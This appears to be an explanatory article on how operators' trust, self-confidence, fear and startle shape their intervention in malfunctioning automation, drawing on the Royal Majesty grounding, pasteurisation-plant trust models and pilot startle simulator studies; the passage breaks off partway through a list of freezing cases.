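# How fear and trust affect operators' ability to intervene in malfunctioning automated systems

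## What an operator must do when automation fails

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person, called the operator, watches over it, ready to step in. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe this work as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Operators include a ship's officer while the autopilot steers and a technician who follows the temperatures in a chemical reactor while a control program works the valves. Neither has to touch anything for most of a shift, and their employers keep them there largely to deal with malfunctions.

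An intervention is any act by which the operator overrides, redirects, pauses or shuts down the system. Operators often intervene late or wrongly, and sometimes not at all. Poor displays and inadequate training explain many of these failures. Others involve the operators' state of mind, particularly how much they trust the system and what they fear might happen if they intervene.

Jobs of this kind are common. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) listed chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit, deep-sea robots and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that a single decision can have serious consequences, and that operators must interpret a lot of information quickly to decide well. AI has since added to the list. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people relying too heavily on AI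 systems in settings from private cars to missile defence. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps, are among the newest systems that need an operator.

Operators can intervene without turning the automation off. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced British railway signallers supervising a program that sets routes for trains. The signallers seldom turned the program off, and then mostly during extreme disruption. But they constantly set routes before the program could, or disabled it over one stretch of track. The program does not show which route it will set next, so they had to predict this from experience. A signaller who expected to step in would often sit up and watch one spot on the screen with a hand on the trackerball.

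### The four stages of intervention

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the operator to someone who works through a talented assistant and must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human help. An intervention therefore has four stages: noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, deciding to act, and carrying out the action.

Noticing a problem, working out what is happening and carrying out a response depend mainly on ability. An operator cannot notice a warning that appears in another room, diagnose a machine mode that nobody has explained, or carry out a shutdown if the control is out of reach or the time has run out. When the operator has enough information and the means to act, deciding whether to do so depends mainly on willingness. This stage also involves authority to stop, which is the recognised right of a particular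 person to halt a system without first asking anyone else. An operator who lacks this authority, or doubts having it, may spend the available minutes looking for permission.

The division matters because the remedies differ. A louder alarm helps an operator who has not noticed the malfunction, but does little for one who heard the alarm, understood it and is afraid to act. The division is not perfectly clean, though, because an operator who trusts a machine completely has less reason to look at it and so may not notice a malfunction. The stages can also happen out of order, since people sometimes take the controls before they know what is wrong.

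### Trust, calibration and self-confidence

Trust is the operator's expectation that the system will do its job when the operator depends on it. The standard account is *Trust in automation*, by the engineers Lee and See (2004), which reviews research on trust between people and examines how much of it applies to machines. It defines trust as an attitude that is relevant only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

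A scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein helps separate trust from reliance. In it, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more time than the task allows. Conversely, Balfe and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which people used unreliable automation during faults because they could not cope by hand. Whether an operator switched the automation on therefore doesn't show whether they trusted it, which is a problem for accident investigators, who often have little other evidence.

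Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and distrust falls short of it. Suppose an operator expects a sensor to be right 99 times in 100, and in clear weather it is. In fog the same sensor is right 60 times in 100, so an operator who still expects 99 now overtrusts it. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows such changes from moment to moment, and "functional specificity" for how well it distinguishes one component or mode of the machine from another. Overtrust tends to produce what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, meaning overreliance on automation. Distrust tends to produce disuse, in which people turn down automation that would have helped them.

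Lee and See identify three kinds of information that people base trust on: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. Lee and See also argue that operators judge a machine by the category it seems to belong to and respond to it emotionally, and seldom calculate how much to trust it. In their view, emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse, which is one reason to treat trust and fear together.

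Being generally inclined to trust automation is different from trusting a particular machine too much. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. The researchers had not expected this. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say this explanation still needs testing.

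Self-confidence, an operator's belief that he or she could do the task by hand, also matters. Operators tend to take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the machine. Experimenters have measured this relation with a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### Complacency and automation bias

Overtrust can cause harm in two ways that accident reports often fail to distinguish. Complacency is monitoring the machine too little, so that the operator misses a failure. Automation bias is following the machine despite contrary evidence. A complacent driver does not look up when the car drifts out of its lane, whereas a driver with automation bias sees a barrier across the road and keeps going because the navigation display shows a through route.

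*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates complacency from automation bias by the kind of error the machine makes at its first failure after a run of correct performance. An operator shows complacency if the machine gives no advice when it should and the operator misses the problem too, and automation bias if the machine gives wrong advice and the operator follows it. Kahn and colleagues count reduced vigilance as part of automation bias, and divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission (the person fails to act because no alert came) and errors of commission (the person follows a wrong instruction). The narrower usage is better suited to intervention, because complacency mostly makes it harder to notice a problem, while automation bias makes it harder to work the problem out. *Complacency and bias in human use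 of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

### Surprise, startle and fear

An automation surprise occurs when an operator discovers that an automated system is doing something unexpected. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) calls these surprises a continuing safety concern and describes two schools of thought about how to explain them. One looks for the error in the individual operator's thinking. The other, which Dekker favours, examines how people and machines together make sense of a situation, and also considers workplace culture and ageing equipment.

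Surprise is the mental reaction to an event that does not fit what the person believed was happening. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus. It lasts longer and impairs more when the person feels threatened, and researchers have measured its effects on pilots in flight simulators. Either reaction can occur without the other. A slammed door startles people even when their beliefs were correct, and an officer who finds the ship in the wrong place may be deeply surprised even though there was no sudden noise.

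Freezing is failing to act under acute stress when action is possible and needed. To an observer, it can look exactly like sensible waiting. An operator who waits ten seconds to read one more gauge has not frozen, but a recording of the controls would show no input for those ten seconds in either case.

Fear can also act slowly, on a person who is thinking quite clearly. Four fears bear on the decision to intervene:

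- Fear of physical harm, to oneself or to people nearby.
- Fear of making things worse. It feeds on uncertainty about the fault, since an operator who does not know what is wrong cannot know what a given switch will do to it.
- Fear of blame, which concerns what will happen to the operator personally: a reprimand, lost standing with colleagues, a lost job.
- Fear of the cost of a needless stop. This cost falls on the enterprise, as lost production or a late arrival, and an operator may worry about it even where nobody would punish the mistake.

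An operator may feel several of these at once, and not all of them lead to inaction, since fear of harm can also make someone press the stop button early. Distinguishing them matters because different things relieve them. For example, a control that is easy to reverse greatly reduces the fear of making things worse, but it doesn't help a watchkeeper who dreads waking the captain for no reason.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

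At about noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston. At 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

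The fault was small. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose at its connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and estimated the ship's position from its last known position and its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for the marker. The autopilot therefore kept the ship's estimated position on course while an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship itself westward.

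Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Lee and See give 24 hours. The NTSB gives "more than 34 hours", which fits the whole passage from the pier to the shoal. The clock times in its report put the grounding about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

Nobody noticed the failure. The receiver chirped for one second in all, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The officers went to the receiver every hour to copy its coordinates onto the chart, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what they meant. The hourly plotting did not check the positions on the screen, though it appeared to, because both sets of positions came from the same receiver.

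The officers had come to rely on a different warning. Earlier lapses in the satellite signal had usually set off a loud alarm on the autopilot, which sounded when the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. This time the receiver was also doing dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB calls the officers' habit primary/backup inversion, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for treating the backup warning as the main one. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned of a similar problem in its manual, saying that an officer who oversees a faultless system might lose interest in overseeing it.

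That much is complacency, but the case is unusual, because the experiments find complacency in people with too many tasks and these were quiet watches in clear weather. The last few hours look more like automation bias. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target close to where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't see the target itself because of glare from the setting sun. He took it for the entrance buoy because the position display made that seem certain, and he told the captain they had passed it. The target was probably another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes.

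The second officer took over at 20:00, and the cues grew stronger. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but he told the master that he had, first when the master telephoned at about 21:45 and again when the master came to the bridge. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it and continued. The NTSB notes in its letter to the cruise line, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), that the chart showed no shallow water in the lane where he thought the ship was.

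Of the four stages, other people had done much of the noticing for him and told him what they found, but he did not work out what was wrong, although he had the means to. The radar in use was on its 6-mile range, and the NTSB concluded that the 12-mile setting would have shown him Nantucket. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The ship's depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the 3 metres usually used at sea.

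At about 22:20 the ship veered to port, swung sharply to starboard and heeled over. The second officer testified that he was alarmed, did not know why the ship was leaving its course, and switched at once from autopilot to manual steering. He made no diagnosis before acting. The master felt the heel and ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, checked the chart and ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. No one on the bridge was slow to decide once he knew that something was wrong, but by then only about five minutes remained before the grounding.

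In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cites the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for its use, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The navigation system had served the ship well for about three years, so the officers' trust was reasonable as a long-run average. In Lee and See's terms, it was low in temporal specificity, because it did not change when the signal was lost, and low in functional specificity, because the officers trusted the whole map without separately judging the receiver that fed it. Their trust also rested almost entirely on past performance. The NTSB found that they lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job while also taking on other new duties.

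### What the evidence leaves out

Most of the account above of trust on the Royal Majesty is inference. The bell log, an automatic record of course and speed, shows when the satellite signal failed. Evidence of what the officers did and said comes from testimony, which can be wrong. The chief officer said that he had compared the receiver with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. Yet about an hour later the ship was many miles off its track, and the NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned. The Board concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. It was more cautious about their reasons, saying that they "may have believed" that years of reliable service had made a second source unnecessary.

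Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, but Balfe and colleagues point out that no direct objective measure of trust exists. They also note that laboratory participants are usually novices who use the system only briefly and have only a stand-in for real incentives. Their results from railway signallers suggest that these differences from real work matter. Laboratory studies consistently find that reliability and competence affect trust most, but for the signallers, whose equipment had to be reliable in any case, the strongest factor was understanding the automation.

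Fear is even harder to establish from the record. The NTSB's account of the voyage contains very few words for emotions, and one of them, "alarmed", refers to the last five minutes. Fear of blame might explain the second officer's false report about the buoy. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had stood watches alone only since 21 May, and the master kept asking about it. But he explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy, which is an explanation based on trust in the GPS. He would have said the same thing on the telephone in either state of mind. The cruise line released him after the accident, and he was no longer in the country by the time the NTSB had further questions.

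## Trust and self-confidence in a simulated pasteurisation plant

An experimenter can ask operators how much they trust a system, introduce a fault on purpose and ask again, whereas an accident investigator has to infer afterwards how much an officer trusted a receiver. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray began running such experiments in the late 1980s with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Moray continued the work with John Lee, who later co-wrote the Lee and See review. Researchers still cite these experiments for their findings that trust recovers gradually after a fault and that self-confidence influences who takes manual control.

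### The plant, the task and the faults

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated Muir and Moray's work, using Japanese students and a new version of the program. In this version, raw milk flows from a vat to a heater, and a three-way valve sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat. Colder milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk, which has burned, goes to waste. The participant tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible.

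The pump has two modes. In manual mode the participant types in a target flow, and in automatic mode the pump matches its flow to the rate at which milk enters the plant. The participant also sets the flow and temperature of the steam that heats the milk. The participant can easily change the pump's mode and change it back at any time, so the experiments deal mostly with deciding to act rather than carrying out the decision.

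Muir and Moray studied faults in how the pump worked and in what its display showed. Some errors were constant, so participants could learn to allow for them, and others varied. After each session, participants filled in questionnaires about their trust, and the experimenters compared the ratings with how much participants used the automatic mode and how closely they monitored it.

The groups were small. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists six participants for Muir and Moray's results and 18 for an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992.

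### How trust fell and recovered

Muir and Moray (1996) found that participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Larger errors lowered it further, but participants became less sensitive as the errors grew.

Participants who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted its other functions less, but they did not extend this distrust to an independent component in the same plant. Their trust showed fairly good functional specificity, much better than that of the officers on the Royal Majesty, but the participants had the advantage of having seen which part was malfunctioning.

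Muir and Moray also found that participants monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Patton gives the correlation as −0.41 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation), but this is a rough figure because it comes from only six people. If this pattern holds more widely, trust delays intervention by making operators slower to notice a fault and then less willing to take over.

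Lee and Moray tracked trust over a longer series of trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of their 1992 results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault continued. Participants may have learned to work around a fault they had come to expect, but the ratings alone cannot show this.

### The time-series model of trust

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which is an equation that predicts each value partly from the values before it. In simplified notation, their model of trust is:

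$$T_t = \varphi T_{t-1} + a_1 P_t + a_2 P_{t-1} + b_1 F_t + b_2 F_{t-1} + e_t$$

- $T_t$ is the operator's trust on trial $t$, and $T_{t-1}$ is trust on the trial before. The coefficient $\varphi$ sets how much of the old trust carries over.
- $P_t$ is how well the plant performed on this trial, and $P_{t-1}$ how well it performed on the previous one. The coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their weights.
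- $F_t$ is the size of any fault on this trial, and $F_{t-1}$ the size of any fault on the previous one, with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$. A fault lowers trust, so $b_1$ is negative.
- $e_t$ is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

Performance and faults have separate terms because a fault can lower trust even when the plant's output does not suffer, as Muir and Moray had also found. The first term makes recovery gradual. If $\varphi$ is 0.6, an operator who has lost three points of trust is still 1.8 points short one trial after the fault ends, and about 1.1 points short after two. The term for the previous trial's fault accounts for the partial recovery of trust while a fault continues. If $b_2$ is positive, a fault lowers trust less on later trials than on the trial when it first appears.

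The model describes how fast trust changes, but not whether that trust matches the system's reliability. Slow recovery of trust is sensible when a fault is intermittent and likely to return, but after a brief fault that has been properly repaired, it leaves the operator needlessly distrustful for several trials.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust did not fully explain who used the automatic controllers. In a further experiment, published in 1994, Lee and Moray had participants rate their trust in the plant's three automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Participants generally used a controller when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and worked manually when their self-confidence was higher. John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments on this relation.

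The rule explains why the same fault can affect two operators differently. Suppose both rate their trust in the automation at 5 out of 10 after a failure. One rates their self-confidence at 7 and takes over. The other rates theirs at 3 and leaves the automation running, despite thinking little of it, because controlling the plant manually seems worse.

People did not follow the rule instantly, however. They tended to stay in the mode that they were already using, a tendency known as inertia. Lee and Moray's second time-series model includes it:

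$$A_t = \psi A_{t-1} + c(T_t - S_t) + k + e_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of trial $t$ that the operator spends in automatic mode, $S_t$ is self-confidence, and $c$ is the weight on the difference between trust and self-confidence, $T_t - S_t$. The term $\psi A_{t-1}$ is the inertia, $k$ is the operator's personal bias towards either mode, and $e_t$ is again random variation. A bias term seems necessary, since Parasuraman and Riley name large individual differences as one reason automation use is hard to predict.

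With these terms, the model accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in how much participants used the three controllers. That is a close fit for behaviour, but not all of it comes from trust and self-confidence, because any model that includes what a person did on the last trial and which mode that person usually prefers will predict the next trial fairly well.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator rates trust and self-confidence out of 10, and the plant works well except for one trial with a fault. Self-confidence stays at 6. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out random variation and the direct effects of the previous trial's performance and fault:

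- Trust is 0.6 times the previous trust, plus 3.2 for good performance, minus 3 on the trial with the fault.
- The share of time in automatic mode is 0.6 times the previous share, plus 0.1 times the difference between trust and self-confidence, plus 0.2 for personal bias.

| Trial (invented numbers) | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 6 | +2.0 | 100% |
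| During the fault | 5.0 | 6 | −1.0 | 70% |
| One trial after | 6.2 | 6 | +0.2 | 64% |
| Two trials after | 6.9 | 6 | +0.9 | 68% |
| Three trials after | 7.4 | 6 | +1.4 | 74% |

Self-confidence exceeds trust only on the trial with the fault. Even then, the operator leaves the automation on 70% of the time because of habit built up beforehand. Use of automatic control is lowest one trial later, when the fault has gone and trust is already recovering, so most of the operator's reaction comes too late to help with the fault.

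Inertia can also prolong distrust. Operators who have switched to manual control see less of how the automatic controller performs, so their distrust can last long after a repair.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In three newer experiments, Patton tested whether the difference between trust and self-confidence is related to the use of automation. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The second, in which participants had to detect hostile ships, showed the same relation, although Patton collected the ratings only at the end. In the third, which used the ship task again, perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both affected how much people used the automation. The 1994 rule therefore holds outside the pasteurisation plant,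 but workload also affects the use of automation.

Trust alone predicts reliance less well. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and reliance in published studies and got 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The correlations in the plant studies vary widely. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use, but Patton lists two values from their paper, 0.71 and −0.16. The three values Patton lists from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are all slightly negative.

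These correlations compare different people, who may use the rating scale differently. Lee and Moray's models also describe changes within the same person from trial to trial, so a low correlation between people does not refute them. It does, however, support the distinction between trust and reliance.

Another of Muir and Moray's findings did not replicate. They had expected trust in a new machine to depend first on how predictable its actions were, then on how dependable it seemed, and finally on faith that it would cope with situations not yet seen. They found the reverse order, with faith first. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.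 Because of that failure, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran further experiments with the reprogrammed plant, reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*

Two other differences matter more for intervention. The Japanese students used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants had, and Jieun Lee concluded that whether a failure occurred, and what type it was, had relatively little effect on trust in the plant. The thesis attributes the greater use of automation to social change since the 1980s, when automated machines were less familiar. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in country and software, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time.

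### Newer studies of drivers and army aviators

Jieun Lee also cites a driving-simulator study by Kraus and colleagues (2019) in which trust recovered fully after a fault. In the first of its two experiments, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated automated car drove them along a motorway. They periodically rated their trust on a seven-point scale. For about half of them, the system malfunctioned partway through, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 at the next rating. By the end of the main drive, it did not differ significantly from the average trust of the people who had no malfunction.

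The drop and recovery agree with the older results, but the recovery was faster and more complete than in Lee and Moray's plant. The faults also differed, as the car malfunctioned once, with mild consequences, and then worked perfectly, whereas Lee and Moray's participants faced a continuing fault. Kraus and colleagues also studied requests to take over the driving, which the car issued when it reached a design limit. Trust dipped and recovered after the first request, but after the second it fell and was still falling at the final rating, shortly afterwards. Repetition may therefore do more lasting damage to trust than a single event, although one final rating is weak evidence for this.

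Their second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether a warning could prevent the drop. Some participants learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and practised with a malfunction. When the system later failed, their trust did not fall significantly (from 5.75 to 5.67), while unprepared participants' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The preparation also did not significantly reduce initial trust. Each group had only 11 to 13 people, and the ratings do not show whether the prepared drivers would have taken the wheel any faster.

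The US Army study *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) looked at what people did as well as what they said. It tested 17 army aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, every aviator handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others.

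The aviators' use of automation depended on the task. On their own initiative, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Neither their general trust in automation, their trust ratings after each trial, nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used it. They performed better with more automation but did not report a lower workload, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept monitoring the automation while it worked.

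This conflicts with the high correlation that Muir and Moray reported, but not with the 1994 rule, because Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. The aviators may have felt less able to keep up the tracking by hand while doing three other things, in which case the type of task was a proxy for self-confidence. A rating scale for self-confidence could have tested this guess. A sample of 17 is also too small to rule out a modest effect of trust. Still, the study's results match Patton's review on the main point, which is that asking operators how much they trust a machine is a poor way to predict whether they will use it.

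### How far this applies to real emergencies

The pasteurisation experiments removed most of what makes a real intervention difficult. A participant who wrongly took over the pump wasted some simulated milk but endangered nobody, and could hand control back a few seconds later. Jieun Lee paid the students 2,460 yen for a session of about three hours, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Of the four fears that affect intervention, the experiments reproduced only the fear of a needless stop, and only faintly, through lost output.

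The participants also expected to choose between modes as part of their job, and Lee and Moray's participants met faults over many trials. An operator in a real plant may meet a particular serious fault only once in a career, without repeated trials in which to adjust. Estimating the models' coefficients requires repeated ratings, and the data from the simulated plant do not show that the same coefficients apply to a frightened person during a first failure. A fall in trust may not change behaviour in an emergency either, since people in one experiment followed a robot that they had already seen fail.

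The findings most likely to apply to real operators are those that do not depend on danger. Real operators also have to compare a machine with their own ability, and they get little manual practice when the machine does nearly all the work. By the 1994 rule, operators who lose self-confidence for this reason can be expected to keep using automation they no longer trust. Danger could lower their confidence further, or make any change of mode seem risky and so add to the inertia. The plant experiments did not test either possibility.

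## Pilots startled in flight simulators

The pasteurisation experiments measured how trust changes after a fault, but a simulated fault in milk processing is not frightening. Flight simulators are closer to real danger because they reproduce the sights and sounds of a cockpit, and the participants are pilots who practise emergencies in them. Researchers have used simulators to measure how well pilots think and act in the first half-minute after a sudden event.

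### How a startle becomes a stress reaction

*The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, describes how a loud bang sends a signal to the amygdala, a brain region that makes a quick first judgement of threat. The first muscles can twitch within 14 milliseconds, whereas the cortex may need more than 500 milliseconds to work out what the noise was. The person flinches away from the noise and turns their attention to it. The startle reaction lasts between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds.

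The reaction fades quickly if the cortex finds no danger, but grows if the danger is real. Adrenaline raises the heart rate and blood pressure in the "fight or flight" response, and a slower hormonal system then releases cortisol, which produces a general stress reaction. Threat also strengthens the startle itself, an effect psychologists call fear-potentiated startle. Martin, Murray and colleagues (2015) argue in *Fear-potentiated startle* that it considerably impairs thinking. The same bang can therefore affect a person very differently in a quiet office and in an aircraft close to the ground.

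The reaction also depends on whether the person sees a way to deal with the problem. *Startle, Freeze and Denial*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, uses a theory from the psychologists Lazarus and Folkman, in which people first judge how threatening an event is and then how they might cope with it. Most pilots try to fix the problem. A pilot who sees no immediate fix, or feels overwhelmed, may instead try to relieve the fear, for instance by ignoring its cause.

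A startled pilot's attention can stay fixed on whatever caused the startle, even when something else matters more. Anxious thoughts take up working memory, the limited store of facts a person is using, and leave less room for airspeed, altitude and the next step of a procedure. The pilot's movements also become clumsy. Griffith Aerospace Safety Centre's *Managing Startle*, a set of training slides, gives a duration of 5 to 10 seconds for impaired movement and up to 30 seconds for impaired thinking. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* gives 30 to 60 seconds for impaired thinking. These estimates rest largely on laboratory experiments from the 1950s to the 1980s, many of which used gunshots or buzzers, and they describe strong startles rather than typical ones.

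An alarm can therefore be too strong as well as too weak. The one-second chirp on the Royal Majesty did not get the officers' attention. A sudden loud alarm ensures that operators notice a malfunction, but may leave them less able to diagnose it in the seconds that follow.

### Surprise and the wrong picture of events

Surprise impairs people differently from startle. Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, explains it with "frames", the explanations people use to connect separate pieces of information. For example, a pilot might attribute a falling speed to a headwind. When a new reading does not fit, the pilot has to find a better frame, which takes effort and time. Until then, the pilot may act quickly and skilfully on a wrong explanation. In an interview with Montague, Landman doubted that a flinch had ever caused a crash. She thought the danger came afterwards,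 when a highly stressed person has to resolve a mismatch between what they see and what they expected.

The absence of something, such as a response from an engine, can cause surprise but not a startle. In practice, people confuse the two. The narrative review cites a search of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many of the others were probably surprises. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the two are often hard to tell apart, and looked for differences in bodily signals.

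*Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey of 200 airline pilots, who reported an average of three automation surprises each per year. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and 1% led to damage. Pilots usually discovered the surprises on their own, often after the automation had already affected the flight.

Martin and his co-authors think that reliable aircraft make both reactions worse. Pilots who almost never meet a malfunction stop expecting one, so a real failure shocks them more. Air Pilots' *The Risk of Startle Reflex* (2021) also links the risk to the reliability of modern aircraft, which makes such events rare even over a whole career. If this is right, years of good performance raise an operator's trust and also intensify the fear when that trust proves wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the simulator studies below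 did not compare pilots used to reliable and unreliable aircraft.

### The missed-approach experiment

In June 2012, Martin and his co-authors tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator of a modern jet they were all qualified to fly. Each pilot flew two landing approaches by hand, using instruments, through cloud that reached down to 100 feet above the ground. A pilot who cannot see the runway at the decision altitude, which was 200 feet, must abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. All 18 should therefore have gone around on both approaches.

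On the first approach, a cargo-hold fire bell and a loud bang went off together at 240 feet. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 12 feet a second, so the pilots had only three or four seconds before they had to act. On the second approach, nothing unusual happened. The experimenters compared the lowest altitude each pilot reached.

Five pilots performed normally and came no lower than 160 to 170 feet, since an aircraft keeps sinking briefly while the pilot starts the climb. Six were slightly late and came down to 140 or 150 feet. The remaining seven performed very poorly, in two opposite ways:

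- Two pilots acted on impulse and began the go-around before they reached the decision altitude. Their lowest points were 220 and 200 feet.
- Five pilots went far too low. Three climbed away after descending to 86, 66 and 56 feet, and two continued with unstable approaches and landed.

These figures come from the list of altitudes in the first conference paper. The paper's text mentions only three pilots below 100 feet, two of whom received an automatic "Pull Up" warning and one of whom finally went around. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) repeat the smaller number in *Pathological Reactions*, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

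On average, the pilots descended 36 feet lower after the bang than on the second approach, a delay of about three seconds. One conference paper reports the probability of such a result by chance as below 0.005, and the other as below 0.05. The probability calculated from the altitudes is about 0.03, so only the weaker claim holds. The average is also misleading about the typical pilot, because nearly all of the effect comes from the five who went far too low. The eleven who performed normally or were slightly late descended on average only about 10 feet lower than on the second approach, a delay of less than a second.

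Afterwards, 14 of the 18 pilots reported noticing a physical reaction, usually a faster heartbeat and a rush of adrenaline, and 11 described a period of confusion or indecision. Many pilots who had felt the startle therefore still performed acceptably. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, the later journal article, reports considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of participants.

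The order of the approaches weakens the comparison. The bang always came on the first one, so the pilots may have done better on the second partly because they had just practised it. The fire bell also signalled a cargo fire, which is a good reason to be on the ground, and the two pilots who landed may have had this in mind. A bang alone would have ruled out that explanation. The two who climbed away early broke procedure but ended up higher than they needed to be. If only the five low approaches are counted as dangerous, the share falls from 39% to 28%.

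The task was also easier than many interventions, because the pilots already knew what to do and at what altitude, and did not have to diagnose a fault or overrule an autopilot. Five experienced pilots still went far too low, which suggests that startle can disrupt people even when they are only carrying out a decision prepared in advance. An operator who must first work out what is wrong has more steps that startle can disrupt.

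### Freezing and denial

Martin also interviewed pilots about emergencies they had experienced. In 15 of the 45 events, pilots reported some degree of denial, in which they ignored the threat or refused to believe in it for a time. The denial was generally brief, and none of these events ended in catastrophe. Martin and his co-authors are more concerned about what they call dynamic denial, in which a person keeps rejecting new information.

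Denial, which relieves fear, can look just like automation bias, which comes from trust in the machine. Either could explain why the second officer of the Royal Majesty did nothing about the lookouts' reports, although his own account suggests it was trust. Martin and his co-authors concede that accident data cannot show whether denial was involved.

Freezing is easier to observe. In the two papers on acute stress reactions, they describe three cases:

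- At Toronto in 1978, an Air Canada captain decided to abandon a take-off. He closed the thrust levers but did not brake or use reverse thrust, and stared straight ahead. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 70 knots, and two people died.
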